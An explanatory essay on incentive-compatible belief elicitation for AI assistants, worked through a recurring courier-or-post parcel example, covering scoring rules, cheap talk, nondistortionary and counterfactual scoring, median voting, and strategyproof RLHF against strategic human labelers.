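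The cheapest rule that passes pays her the cost of the action the assistant took minus the cost of the action she would have chosen, given her report. After an honest 0.6, the assistant sends the parcel by post, then pays her $50 if it is late and collects $30 if it is on time. Either way she ends up $30 out of pocket, just as if she had bought the courier, so the assistant has in effect sold her insurance. If her 0.6 is right, this side bet is worth $18 to her on average. But the assistant puts the chance of a late parcel at 0.12, which means the bet costs her $20.40 on average, so an assistant meant to serve her would be profiting from what it takes to be her mistake. The rule also gives her no reason to be precise, because every report above 0.375 (the belief at which an $80 loss justifies a $30 courier) leads to the same payments.

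No payment is necessary if the decision maker would always take the action the expert wants. A lie then leaves her worse off if it changes the decision, and otherwise makes no difference to her. Boutilier thinks organizations often come close to this, since employees' incentives usually match the firm's reasonably well. The courier user's assistant doesn't fit this case, even though it serves only her, because it acts on its own probability of 0.12, whereas Boutilier's decision maker adopts the expert's probability.

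### Deterring the lie with a bigger payment

Instead of using the charge, the assistant could raise the quadratic payment. A misreport costs the user the full payment times the squared error. To deter the lie, the full payment must exceed the courier's value to her divided by the squared distance between her belief and 0.12.

| Belief | Loss if late | Courier's worth to her | Squared distance to 0.12 | Payment must exceed |
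|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $80 | $18 | 0.2304 | about $78 |
| 0.2 | $200 | $10 | 0.0064 | $1,562 |
| 0.13 | $300 | $9 | 0.0001 | $90,000 |
| 0.121 | $300 | $6.30 | 0.000001 | $6.3 million |

The payment gets so large in the last two rows because a user who would lose $300 still wants the courier when her belief is at the threshold. As her belief approaches 0.12 from above, her gain from lying falls only to $6, while the cost of the lie falls to zero, so no finite payment deters everyone in that range. If her loss is below $250, she stops wanting the courier before her belief falls to 0.12, and a finite payment is enough. For a $200 loss, about $1,667 deters lying at every belief.

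Oddly, the users whom no payment can deter are those who should get the courier even at the assistant's own odds. But the same arithmetic applies when interests really do conflict. For example, an employer's assistant might approve couriers only for reports above 0.5, while a courier saves the employee $5 worth of trouble whatever happens to the post. If she believes the probability is 0.49, a quadratic payment would have to exceed $50,000 to stop her from reporting slightly more than 0.5.

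Boutilier suggests choosing a scoring rule whose convex curve bends most sharply near the thresholds where a wrong decision would be harmful, since lies elsewhere don't change the decision. This gives a stronger incentive for honesty near those thresholds with the same payments. But under any proper rule with bounded payments, the expected payment a user loses by reporting a belief just across a threshold still shrinks to zero as her true belief approaches it.

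Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, turn this into a general limit. In their example, a city consults a climate scientist about flood barriers, and the scientist has ties to a construction company. They prove that if the decision responds to beliefs at all and the city doesn't know the scientist's stake, no finite budget rules out manipulation. At worst, the decision moves by at least

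(largest stake ÷ budget) × sensitivity

where sensitivity measures how strongly the ideal decision depends on beliefs. For one expert and spending that rises in a straight line with the report, it is roughly the square of the line's slope. Doubling the budget therefore halves the guaranteed minimum but never removes it. A bribe is different, because the briber has to pay for it. Wüthrich and colleagues show that a large enough finite budget can make bribery unprofitable and restore exact honesty.

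The lies that are hardest to deter may do little harm. If a late parcel costs the employer $60, a $30 courier breaks even when the probability of lateness is 0.5. If the employee believes it is 0.49 and overstates it to get the courier, the employer spends $30 to avoid an expected loss of $29.40 and is 60 cents worse off. Boutilier uses the same observation to bound the decision maker's losses. This is reassuring when the decision maker is indifferent at the threshold, but less so for a fixed safety rule such as the one about lithium batteries, where each small lie puts other people at risk.

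### The charge depends on what the assistant wants to learn

The compensation rule depended on the assistant knowing that she would lose $80. An assistant that knew this would have no need to ask for her belief, because it could multiply $80 by 0.12, get $9.60 and send the parcel by post. It asks so that it can separate the effect of her belief on her past choices from the effect of her loss, and it can't set the right charge until it has done so.

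Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, studies schemes that ask a person only for her probability and base both her payment and the action on her report. Suppose that, whatever she believes, she might have either of two different stakes in the decision. Cowgill proves that if such a scheme makes honesty best for everyone, it must take the action with the same probability whatever she reports.

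To see why, suppose two people have the same belief but different stakes, and both answer honestly. They face the same payments, and the gap between the payments for the two outcomes determines how fast each person's expected result changes as their shared belief changes. Their expected results therefore always differ by the same amount. That amount also equals the difference between their stakes multiplied by the chance of the action, so the chance can't vary with the belief.

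Cowgill's stakes are fixed sums, while the courier's value depends on whether the post is late, but the argument still holds. If x(p) is the chance of getting the courier after an honest report of p, the expected results of users with losses of $200 and $300 differ by 100 × p × x(p). The slopes of those results differ by 100 × x(p), because a small increase in probability is worth more to the user with more to lose. Both differences can hold at every belief only if x(p) is constant.

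One solution is to ask about the stake too. In Cowgill's example, a firm gains one unit from expanding a factory if demand is high and loses one if it is low. The manager privately knows the probability of high demand and her own stake in expanding, which is between −1 and 1. The firm asks for both numbers, expands if they add up to at least 1, and charges her one unit if it expands and demand is low. With stake θ and belief p, she expects θ − (1 − p) from an expansion, which is positive exactly when θ + p is above 1. If she reports both numbers honestly, the firm expands exactly when she wants it to, so she can't gain by misreporting either one.

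This contract ensures that the decision uses her belief, but it doesn't give her a strict incentive to state the belief accurately, because any two reports that lead to the same decision pay her the same. The firm could have just offered her the deal and let her say yes or no. An assistant trying to learn why a user wants something would learn little more this way than by watching her choose.

Small stakes can also be expensive to deal with. In one of Cowgill's cases, the firm stands to gain or lose $1 million, while the manager stands to gain or lose at most $5,000. If the firm could see her forecast, its ideal rule would go from rejecting every manager to approving every manager within one percentage point of forecast. To keep that rule when the forecast is private, the firm would have to raise managers' expected pay by about $121,280. It does better by spreading the shift from rejection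 to approval over 19.3 percentage points, which costs $3,950 in extra pay and $2,900 in worse decisions. If the firm knew her stake, it could cancel it through her pay and avoid both costs. In Cowgill's model, cutting the range of stakes to an eighth reduces the value of learning the stake only to about a quarter.

In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) study people who have private wants and private information about a fact that matters to all of them. They show that, in general, messages alone cannot produce efficient decisions, even under favorable conditions. Their remedy uses data that arrive after the decision. They apply it to systems built on large language models, where users' engagement reveals some of what the designer needs. In the courier case, these data would be a record of whether the post was late.

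### Knowing the stake roughly

Cowgill's theorem is about exact honesty from everyone, but an assistant might settle for nearly honest answers. Boutilier shows that rough knowledge of the expert's stakes is enough to limit what she can gain by lying. Suppose the decision maker can place each of the expert's possible gains and losses within a range no wider than δ, and calculates the charge from an estimate inside each range. The expert can then gain at most 2δ by lying, because the estimate may be too low by δ for the action she wants and too high by δ for the other one. If every estimate sits at the same relative point in its range, such as the midpoint, the two errors differ by at most δ, so the limit is δ.

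Suppose the assistant knows that lateness would cost the courier user between $60 and $100, so δ is $40. The assistant uses the midpoint, $80, but she would actually lose $100. At a belief of 0.6, the courier is worth $30 to her and the charge averages $18, so she still gains $12 by lying. With the charge, a quadratic payment of just over $52 would deter her. Without it, the payment would have to be about $130.

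But a mistaken charge can also create a new reason to misreport. If she believes 0.13, she doesn't want the courier, which would cost her $17 more than it is worth. The assistant estimates that loss at $19.60 and pays her that amount for having the courier. She can therefore make $2.60 by lowering her report by 0.01, and the quadratic payment would have to exceed $26,000 to stop her.

Boutilier's limits also cap how far she will misreport her belief. Under the quadratic rule with midpoint estimates, the payment times the square of the misreport can't exceed δ. If δ is $40 and the payment is $4,000, she will misreport by at most 0.1, and the assistant must quadruple the payment to halve that maximum.

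Boutilier points out that a chief strategy officer nearly always has some idea of what a division head would gain from a project. An assistant's knowledge of what its user would gain is less consistent. It may have seen the invoice for the contents of a user's parcel or a contract with a penalty for late delivery. Either would narrow the range of what she might gain, but her past courier purchases alone would not.

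### Hiding or randomizing the decision rule

The assistant could instead make it harder for her to know which lie to tell. Boutilier considers a decision maker who rewards the expert with an ordinary score but keeps the decision rule secret. The expert has to guess the threshold, so a lie is less likely to get her what she wants, and her incentive to lie usually falls. But an expert who is fairly sure of the threshold will still misreport a belief close to it. Randomizing the decision can have a similar effect, for example with a "softmax" policy, which usually picks the best action but sometimes picks others, with worse actions chosen less often.

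To the user the two can look identical. Suppose she thinks the secret threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A report of r then gives her a chance of 1 − r of getting the courier, exactly as if the assistant had announced that it would draw lots with those odds. If the courier is worth $18 to her and the full quadratic payment is M dollars, she chooses r to maximize

18 × (1 − r) − M × (r − p)²

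which gives r = p − 9/M, as long as that is not below zero. With a belief of 0.6 and a payment of $100, she reports 0.51. With $1,000 she reports 0.591. There is no longer a belief at which the temptation explodes, but now she shades her answer a little at every belief.

Under a softmax policy, curvature in the scoring rule seems unable to make honesty exactly best when the stake is uncertain, although Boutilier sketches an argument that enough curvature could. Cowgill's theorem covers randomized actions. In the formula above, the gain from a very small lie is proportional to the size of the lie, while the loss in score is proportional to its square, so some small lie always leaves the user better off.

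Randomizing also means that the assistant sometimes knowingly does the wrong thing. If the courier user honestly reports 0.6, the lottery gives her a courier 40% of the time. By the assistant's estimate, a $30 courier saves her $9.60 on average, so each unnecessary booking wastes $20.40, and her honest report loses her about $8 on average. The assistant could waste less by confining the lottery to reports near 0.12, but the chance of a courier would then change more steeply with her report, so she would gain more from shading it slightly.

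Secrecy avoids this waste, but it becomes less effective as a user who sends parcels every week tries different answers. Until then, she may skew her answer in either direction. A good compensation rule doesn't need secrecy or disclosure. As Boutilier notes, the decision maker can announce the score and promise to deduct the value of whatever action it later takes. The expert only has to be able to verify that action afterwards.

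### When no money changes hands

Assistants don't normally pay users for their answers. Economists call communication that is free and that nobody can check "cheap talk", and the standard model is in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a number that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver acts after hearing the sender's message. Because the two want somewhat different actions, the sender can't credibly convey the exact number. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behavior, the message reveals only which of several intervals the number is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it.

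An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through the simplest case. In an assistant's terms, suppose the assistant chooses how cautious to be on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants its caution to equal the user's belief, while she wants 0.1 more caution than that. Each side's loss is the squared distance from what it wants, and the assistant thinks every belief between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the assistant took her reports at face value, she would add 0.1 to each one, and the assistant, knowing this, would stop taking them at face value.

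What survives is a report of "low" or "high", with a cut at some belief t. On hearing "low", the assistant assumes the middle of the lower interval and chooses t/2. On hearing "high", it chooses (t + 1)/2. For the cut to hold, a user whose belief is exactly t must be indifferent between the two, so the caution she wants, t + 0.1, must be halfway between them:

t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (t + 1)/2]

This gives t = 0.3. The assistant chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". The upper interval has to be wider, because a user with a belief of 0.25 would say "high" if that didn't make the assistant go further than the user wants.

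With a bias of 0.1, the assistant can learn at most which side of 0.3 she is on, because three usable messages would require a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083. She may type 0.55 or 0.72, but the assistant learns nothing more from the exact number. With a bias of 0.25 or more, she can't convey anything. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which the assistant ignores her and she therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful.

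Even one coarse message reduces the assistant's average squared error from 1/12, or 0.083, to 0.031. The user's bias hurts her too. Her average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if she could commit to honesty. When the disagreement is this small, the assistant would also do better by deferring to her than by discounting what she says. If it always supplied the caution she asked for, she would ask for exactly what she wanted, and it would miss its own target by 0.1 every time, for a squared error of 0.01.

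Some of this fits an AI assistant well. Users can tell it anything without a direct penalty, and it usually can't check what they believe. The basic prediction also has some support from laboratory tests by Cai and Wang in 2006, which *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) reviews. In those tests, less information got through as the two sides' preferences diverged.

Some other assumptions of Crawford and Sobel's model fit assistants badly. In the model, both sides know the bias, whereas an assistant doesn't know the user's stake and may not know which way she wants to push it. The bias is also fixed, but how much the courier user wants the courier depends on how likely she thinks a delay is. The model's receiver can't promise in advance how it will respond, while a developer can fix an assistant's decision rule and publish it. The model also assumes that users have worked out exactly how the assistant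 will interpret them, though many real users presumably just answer the question.

The courier decision also has only two possible outcomes, so the assistant can learn even less from what a user says. A user who knows the rule and cares only about the result will give any number that gets her the delivery she prefers. Once the assistant realizes this, it can learn from her number only whether she wants the courier or is happy with post, which her purchase had already shown.

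### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

The example so far has assumed that the post office publishes its delays. If it didn't, booking the courier would remove the evidence the assistant needs to score her answer. This problem would arise even if she were an expert with no stake in the decision.

Researchers began studying this problem through decision markets, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson. Traders forecast what would happen under each possible action, the decision maker picks the action with the best forecast, and the bets on the other actions are void. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can reward a lie. Suppose a company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar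 has only a 1/3 chance. The market rewards experts for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert thinks is the worse project, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction.

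Voiding unobserved bets would also fail for the courier user. If the assistant paid the $10 quadratic score only when it used the post, it would in effect pay her to give up the courier. Suppose her belief is 0.1 and she would lose $350 if the parcel were late. The courier is then worth $5 to her. If she reported 0.13, she would lose the courier but collect about $9.09 on average, so she now has a reason to overstate her worry.

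If the decision rule always picks one action with certainty, no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for every forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved this in 2010, according to Chen and Kash's *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011), and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) generalizes the result. The decision maker can still get an honest forecast for the action it takes, which may be all it needs, or it can simply ask which action to take. Chen and colleagues work out when payments can make an expert recommend the action the decision maker would prefer, and Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study payments for a recommendation together with a forecast of its result. These methods assume the expert has no preference between the actions, so they don't cover the courier user.

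To get strictly honest forecasts for every action, the decision maker must give every action some chance of being chosen. It must also scale up part of the score for unlikely actions, because people rarely see their results. If the assistant used the post for one in 20 of the users who should have a courier, it would have to multiply that part of those users' scores by 20. It would also send their parcels by a route it thought was wrong for them, to check what they had told it.

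## Asking about a belief without distorting the choice it explains

Paying people to report their beliefs accurately can change what they do as well as what they say. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, describe a student who answers a multiple-choice question and then states the probability that her answer is right. If the researcher pays her for the accuracy of that probability, she may do best by picking an obviously wrong answer and confidently reporting that it is wrong.

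Suppose the student gives answer A a 0.4 chance of being right, B 0.35, C 0.25 and D 0. A right answer earns $5, and the $10 quadratic rule pays for the stated probability.

| Answer chosen | Expected pay for the answer | Honest report | Expected pay for the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 0.4 | $7.60 | $9.60 |
| D | $0 | 0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The student earns 40 cents more by failing on purpose, because the quadratic rule pays the most for justified certainty and the student can be certain only about D. This is a distortion, meaning that the reward for answering the belief question changes the main decision it is attached to.

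Pęski and Stewart see the same weakness in a well-known experiment on gender and competition, Niederle and Vesterlund's *Do Women Shy Away From Competition?* (2005). Participants in groups of four added up sets of five two-digit numbers for five minutes. In the tournament, the top scorer earned $2 per correct answer and the others earned nothing. Participants also guessed their own rank and received a bonus if they were right. Someone who was unlikely to come first could add badly on purpose, guess last place, and probably collect the bonus, with almost nothing to lose in the tournament.

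Niederle and Vesterlund explained each task just before people did it, which makes this kind of planning harder. But a question is no longer a surprise when a researcher repeats it, and Pęski and Stewart consider a surprise question misleading if the experiment depends on people believing they can safely treat the main task on its own. An assistant that regularly asks the same user about her beliefs couldn't rely on surprise either.

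The courier user would face a similar temptation if the assistant let her choose a delivery method and then paid her, by the $10 quadratic rule, to say how likely her parcel was to be late. If she chooses the courier, which is always on time, she can report 0 and collect $10, whereas if she chooses the post, she reports her belief of 0.6 and expects $7.60. The reward therefore works like a $2.40 discount on the courier. Normally she would buy the courier only if lateness would cost her at least $50, but the discount lowers that threshold to $46. If the assistant ignores the discount, it will overestimate how much lateness would cost some users.

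### Which questions a researcher can safely reward

In Pęski and Stewart's model, a person chooses an action a without knowing the state of the world θ, and her payoff u(a; θ) depends on both. The researcher then asks for her expectation of some quantity X(a; θ), which may depend on her action. The researcher can reward her answer without distorting her choice if some payment scheme, whatever she believes, makes the honest answer strictly the best one and leaves her set of best actions the same as it was without the question.

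Pęski and Stewart prove that such a scheme always exists if the question is "aligned" with the payoff:

X(a; θ) = κ(a) + γ(a) × [u(a; θ) + d(θ)]

The terms κ and γ can depend on her choice but not on how the world turns out, and γ can't be zero. Since the researcher knows what she chose, they can undo both terms and work with u + d. The researcher then uses a version of the price list, which gives her a better chance of the prize the higher her expectation of u + d. The extra term d can depend on how the world turns out but not on her choice, so she gets the best chance of the prize by choosing the action with the highest expected payoff, which is what she wanted to do anyway.

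This argument requires a reward that rises steadily with her expectation. Under the quadratic rule, the reward falls and then rises as her expectation increases, but Healy shows that the reward curve for any price list starts flat at an expectation of 0 and never falls. For the student, a price list on the answer being right gives a 58% chance of the prize after choosing A and 50% after choosing D, so the reward favors the better answer. The wording still matters, because if the researcher used the same list for the answer being *wrong*, A would give 68% and D 100%, and the reward would again favor failing.

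"What do you expect to gain from this choice?" is aligned in every decision problem because it is about the payoff itself. "How much would you pay to have your choice replaced by whichever one turns out best?" is also aligned, and it measures expected regret. If lateness would cost the courier user $80 and she believes the post has a 0.6 chance of being late, her honest answer to the second question is $12 after choosing the courier (a 0.4 chance of wasting $30) and $30 after choosing the post (a 0.6 chance of being $50 worse off).

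A researcher often can't reward honest answers to the similar question "How likely is it that your choice is the best one?" without distorting the choice, because the answer doesn't reflect how much the person loses when her choice is not the best. The question works in the student's case because every right answer earns the same prize and every wrong one earns nothing, so the chance of being right equals the expected payoff divided by the prize. If wrong answers could earn partial credit, this would no longer hold.

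For example, suppose someone guesses which weekday a parcel will arrive, earning $10 for the exact day and $5 for being one day off. She gives Monday a 0.42 chance, Wednesday 0.30 and Thursday 0.28. Her best guess is Wednesday, which earns $4.40 on average, compared with $4.20 for Monday, because it also earns $5 if the parcel comes on Thursday. But a $10 price list on her guess being exactly right adds an average of $5.45 if she guesses Wednesday and $5.88 if she guesses Monday, so she earns more overall by guessing Monday. Pęski and Stewart prove that no other payment scheme would remove this distortion in this kind of problem.

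The aligned questions have a serious drawback for an assistant. Pęski and Stewart assume that the researcher knows the person's payoffs and observes both her action and the state, as is normal in a laboratory. They add that when a researcher can't observe everything, willingness to pay is often all that's left to ask about. But the courier user's willingness to pay reveals only the product of her belief and her loss, and the assistant asked about her belief to separate the two.

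A researcher can also reward answers to any question whose subject doesn't depend on the person's choice. As long as the courier is never late, the assistant can ask the user "How likely is the post to be late?" whichever delivery she chose, and score her answer against the post office's records. The only uncertainty is then whether the post will be late, so one probability describes her whole belief.

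### Why ties between choices matter

If the reward distorts a user's choice, it will do so where she is nearly indifferent between two actions. Pęski and Stewart call two actions "adjacent" if, at some belief, they are tied for best and every other action is worse. They prove that a researcher can reward answers to a question without distorting the choice only if the question is aligned with the payoff on every adjacent pair.

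The reason goes back to the convex curve behind every proper scoring rule. Plotted against her belief, her best expected payment is a straight line wherever she keeps giving the same report, and it bends wherever her honest report changes. In the weekday game, compare these two beliefs:

| | Monday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Belief 2 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

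Monday and Wednesday are tied at an expected $4.20 each under both beliefs and every mixture of the two. If she guesses Monday, her chance of being exactly right stays at 0.42, so her reward follows a straight line between the two beliefs. If she guesses Wednesday, that chance rises from 0.30 to 0.36, so her reward follows a curve. A straight line and a curve can't match at every point, so the reward must break the tie somewhere.

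How restrictive this is depends on which actions can tie. Any two answers to a multiple-choice question can tie, and if there are at least four answers and the payoffs vary enough, only questions aligned across all the answers are safe. When the actions lie on a scale, such as forecasts from 0 to 100%, usually only neighbors tie, so the question needs to be aligned only within each neighboring pair. One popular measure of confidence, the probability that a forecast is within some distance of the right answer, fails even this weaker condition. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber ask such a question without paying for accuracy. Pęski and Stewart show that a researcher couldn't reward accurate answers to it without distorting the forecast, and suggest asking about expected regret.

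In a test with many questions, a researcher can reward a student for stating the score they expect without giving them a reason to change their answers, but can't safely reward them for stating the chance of reaching some minimum score. In Pęski and Stewart's deliberately silly example, a test asks the same question four times, with four possible answers. If the most likely answer has a 40% chance of being right, a student who gives it all four times expects a score of 1.6 but has only a 40% chance of scoring above zero. A student who gives a different answer each time is certain to score exactly 1, and can therefore report with complete confidence that the score will be above zero.

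A researcher can pay a student for accurately predicting how much their score will improve between the two halves of a test. The student could increase the improvement by doing badly in the first half on purpose, but they would lose the pay for right answers. If the reward for the prediction is small enough compared with that pay, they have no incentive to do so.

### When the question comes after an earlier choice

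*Nondistortionary elicitation of beliefs in dynamic problems*, a set of slides by Pęski and Stewart (2026), extends the model to people who make one choice, learn something and then choose again. Questions about the overall payoff remain safe if the researcher asks them at the first choice. But if the first choice affects how much the person will learn, the researcher can't reward answers to any informative question at the second stage without distorting the first choice.

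Suppose the courier user can pay $2 to find out for certain whether the post will be late before she chooses a delivery method. If the assistant later pays her for the accuracy of her stated belief about the post, looking it up raises her expected payment from $7.60 to $10. That $2.40 gain makes the lookup worth buying, even if lateness would matter so little to her that she'd use the post regardless. Asking about the post whichever delivery method she chooses doesn't solve this, because the reward has already affected her decision to look. The assistant would have to ask for her belief before she makes that decision.

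### Scoring every option, including the ones she turned down

The example so far has assumed that the courier is always on time. Suppose instead that the user thinks the courier has a 0.1 chance of being late, compared with 0.6 for the post. Asking only about the delivery she chose still favors the courier, because an honest answer earns her $9.10 on average with the courier and $7.60 with the post. The courier costs $30 and lowers the risk of lateness by 0.5, so she should buy it if lateness would cost her more than $60. The extra $1.50 lowers that threshold to $57.

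Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?*, propose asking the same question about every action the person could have taken. Their "counterfactual scoring rule" scores all the answers, whichever action the person took. For a choice between post and courier, the assistant asks how likely late delivery is by post and how likely it is by courier.

| Question | Honest answer | Expected score if she uses the post | Expected score if she uses the courier |
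|---|---|---|---|
| By post? | 0.6 | $7.60 | $7.60 |
| By courier? | 0.1 | $9.10 | $9.10 |
| Total | | $16.70 | $16.70 |

The reward no longer depends on her choice, so it gives her no reason to change it. In general, if Y(a; θ) is the quantity in question and rⱼ is her answer for action aⱼ, she receives

u(a; θ) − Σⱼ [Y(aⱼ; θ) − rⱼ]²

Her action appears only in the first term of the total and her reports only in the second. Chen and colleagues turn this total into a chance of winning a fixed prize to keep her attitude to risk from affecting her action or reports.

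They prove that the method works for any question and any payoffs, so the researcher doesn't have to worry about alignment. It also suits the courier user's assistant, which doesn't know how much she would lose if a delivery were late. The assistant can still add the same score to either delivery, provided she doesn't use one payment to offset a bad result from the other. Unlike a question about what she expects to gain, the two questions also let the assistant learn her beliefs separately from her loss.

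The assistant does need to know what would have happened if she had chosen the other delivery service. In a multiple-choice test, the researcher can check every option against the answer key. For the parcel, the assistant would need records showing whether each service would have delivered on time that day, and the lack of such records was already an obstacle to paying users for influential answers.

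Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with Niederle and Vesterlund's experiment, where people choose between the tournament and a piece rate of 50 cents per correct answer. To learn how likely someone thinks she is to earn at least a given amount, the researcher would ask her about both schemes. But if she chooses before doing the sums, the scheme may affect how well she performs, and nobody will see how she would have done under the other one. In the experiment's last task, people chose how to be paid for sums they had already done, so the researchers could calculate exactly what each person would earn under either scheme.

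### How many questions it takes

With two deliveries, the rule needs two questions. Each service may or may not be late, so there are four possible states, and describing her full belief would take three numbers. The rule saves more questions when there are many more states than actions. When there are many actions but few states, Chen and colleagues recommend asking for the full belief.

With many actions and many states, the researcher may be able to calculate some answers from others. Suppose a user has ten parcels and can send each by post or courier, which gives 1,024 combinations. To learn how many parcels she expects to be late, the assistant needs only 11 questions, one about sending everything by post and one about switching each parcel in turn to the courier. It can then calculate the expected number for any combination by adding the relevant differences to the all-post answer.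 The chance that at least one parcel is late can't be calculated this way, so the counterfactual scoring rule requires all 1,024 questions.

The general method is to make a table of Y with a row for each action and a column for each state, then find its rank (the number of rows that can't be built from the others). *The Counterfactual Scoring Rule* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a newer version of the work, first removes the part of the question that the task payoff already covers. The rank of what remains is the minimum number of questions. A researcher who will accept some distortion can also group similar actions and ask one question per group.

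These methods keep the reward for the user's answer from affecting her choice, but they assume that the researcher does nothing else with the answer. If the assistant will also use her answers to decide whether to book couriers in future, she still has a reason to misreport her beliefs.

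## When many users' answers shape one shared model

Suppose three people share an office assistant, and one setting controls how cautious it is with everybody's parcels, from 0 (always ordinary post) to 1 (always the courier). Their ideal settings are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The assistant's only goal is to serve them, but one setting can't match all three ideals. Each person wants the shared setting closer to her own ideal, so she has a reason to misreport it.

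### Averages and medians

If the assistant averages honest answers, the setting is 0.5. The third user can raise it to 0.53 by saying 1 instead of 0.9. The others can exaggerate too. If the first says 0 and the second says 0.2 while the third still says 1, the average is 0.4, and nobody can do better by changing only her own answer. That may be a tolerable compromise, but the assistant can no longer learn from these answers what anyone wants.

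If the assistant uses the median, the setting is 0.4, and it stays there even if the third user exaggerates and answers 1. She can move it only by answering below 0.4, and the first user only by answering above 0.4, and either move would take it further from what that user wants. The second user already has her ideal setting. The median is therefore strategyproof here, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others say.

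This works if preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one favorite point on the scale and likes settings less the further they are from it in either direction. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the strategyproof rules that can reach every setting are here exactly the generalized medians (recounted in Panda and Pramanik, 2026, *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*). A designer can make one by adding fixed dummy votes, for example to tilt the result toward caution.

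The median ignores how far the other users' ideals are from it. If the third user's ideal were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the setting would still be 0.4. The assistant could instead pick one of the three users at random and use her ideal, which is called random dictatorship. The setting would be 0.5 on average, the same as when the assistant averages honest answers, but the third user would no longer gain by saying 1, because if the assistant picked her, she would get 1 instead of the 0.9 she wanted.

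### Choices that don't fit on one scale

Suppose nine users vote on whether the assistant should use the post, a courier or a parcel locker. Four want the post, three want the courier, and two want the locker but would take the courier over the post. If everyone votes honestly, the post wins with four votes. If the two who want the locker vote for the courier instead, the courier wins with five, and they are better off.

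Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every rule except dictatorship sometimes gives someone a reason to lie if there are three or more alternatives, each can win, and people may rank them in any order. Virginia Tech's *Dr. Eric Bahel has paper accepted for publication* (2019) summarizes the theorem for a general audience. The theorem doesn't apply to single-peaked preferences because they rule out some rankings.

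### Labelers who want to steer the model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labelers compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who choose answers to influence the final model.

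In this setup, each of k labelers compares n pairs of answers. Every answer has d known features, and a labeler's reward from it is a weighted sum of those features. Only she knows her weights. Her choices are noisy, but she picks the better answer more reliably when the difference in reward is bigger. A strategic labeler chooses as if she had different weights. The system receives only the choices, and its goal is the behavior with the highest average reward.

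One of their examples has two features, say brevity and warmth. The first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both. Answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75, and the first labeler gets 0.5. If she pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's total falls to 0.5, so B wins and she gets 0.75. A method designed to protect the worst-off labeler fails in a similar way, because she can pretend that A would give her 0.

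Another example shows how a single liar can do great damage. A labeler claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, so the system picks an answer full of it. That answer is slightly good for her and worthless to everyone else. The example works only if the other labelers' preferences are so mild that together they count for no more than one claim at full strength.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labelers achieves only 1/k of the best possible average reward. They treat the model's possible behaviors as candidates in an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With 100 labelers, for example, the method might always follow one who slightly prefers A to B, even though the other 99 love B and get almost nothing from A. More data doesn't help, because the loss remains even when the method correctly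 estimates what people want.

To avoid this result, they assume that the model can adjust each feature independently. The best policy then turns features with positive weights fully up and features with negative weights fully down. Taking the median weight for each feature amounts to a majority vote on whether to turn it up or down, so a labeler gains nothing by exaggerating how much she cares.

Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first finds the weights that best explain each labeler's choices (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE) and puts a margin of error around them. It then works out every feature-by-feature median that those margins allow, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable one. If the system could observe the reported weights directly, honesty would be exactly optimal. Because it has to estimate them, a labeler may still gain a little by lying,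 up to an amount proportional to

κ × √(d/n)

where κ is larger if her comparisons cover the model's possible behaviors poorly. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons from her. The loss in average reward has a limit with two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). Adding labelers shrinks the first part but increases the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

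The method depends heavily on the independence assumption. The brevity lover's lie worked because the model couldn't be as brief as B and as warm as A at the same time. If it could, the two labelers would have had no conflict. The guarantee on average reward also requires the median weight to approach the average weight as more labelers join, which doesn't happen in a lopsided population. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, but the median is −0.1, so the method turns the feature down however many labelers there are.

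### Voting on each answer separately

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require features to be independent. It considers rules that settle each query by a vote between two answers, counting which answer each person prefers but not how strongly. It proves that every such rule is strategyproof if extra support never hurts an answer and a unanimous vote always wins. Random dictatorship is one of these rules. By varying its answers, a single model can match random dictatorship's average effect on each person, or come as close as the designer likes.

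Ordinary RLHF is close to random dictatorship, which answers each query by picking a random labeler and following her choice. Training on everyone's pooled choices has the same effect on average if the training queries match those the model faces later. Pooled RLHF is therefore strategyproof when labelers always pick the answer they prefer.

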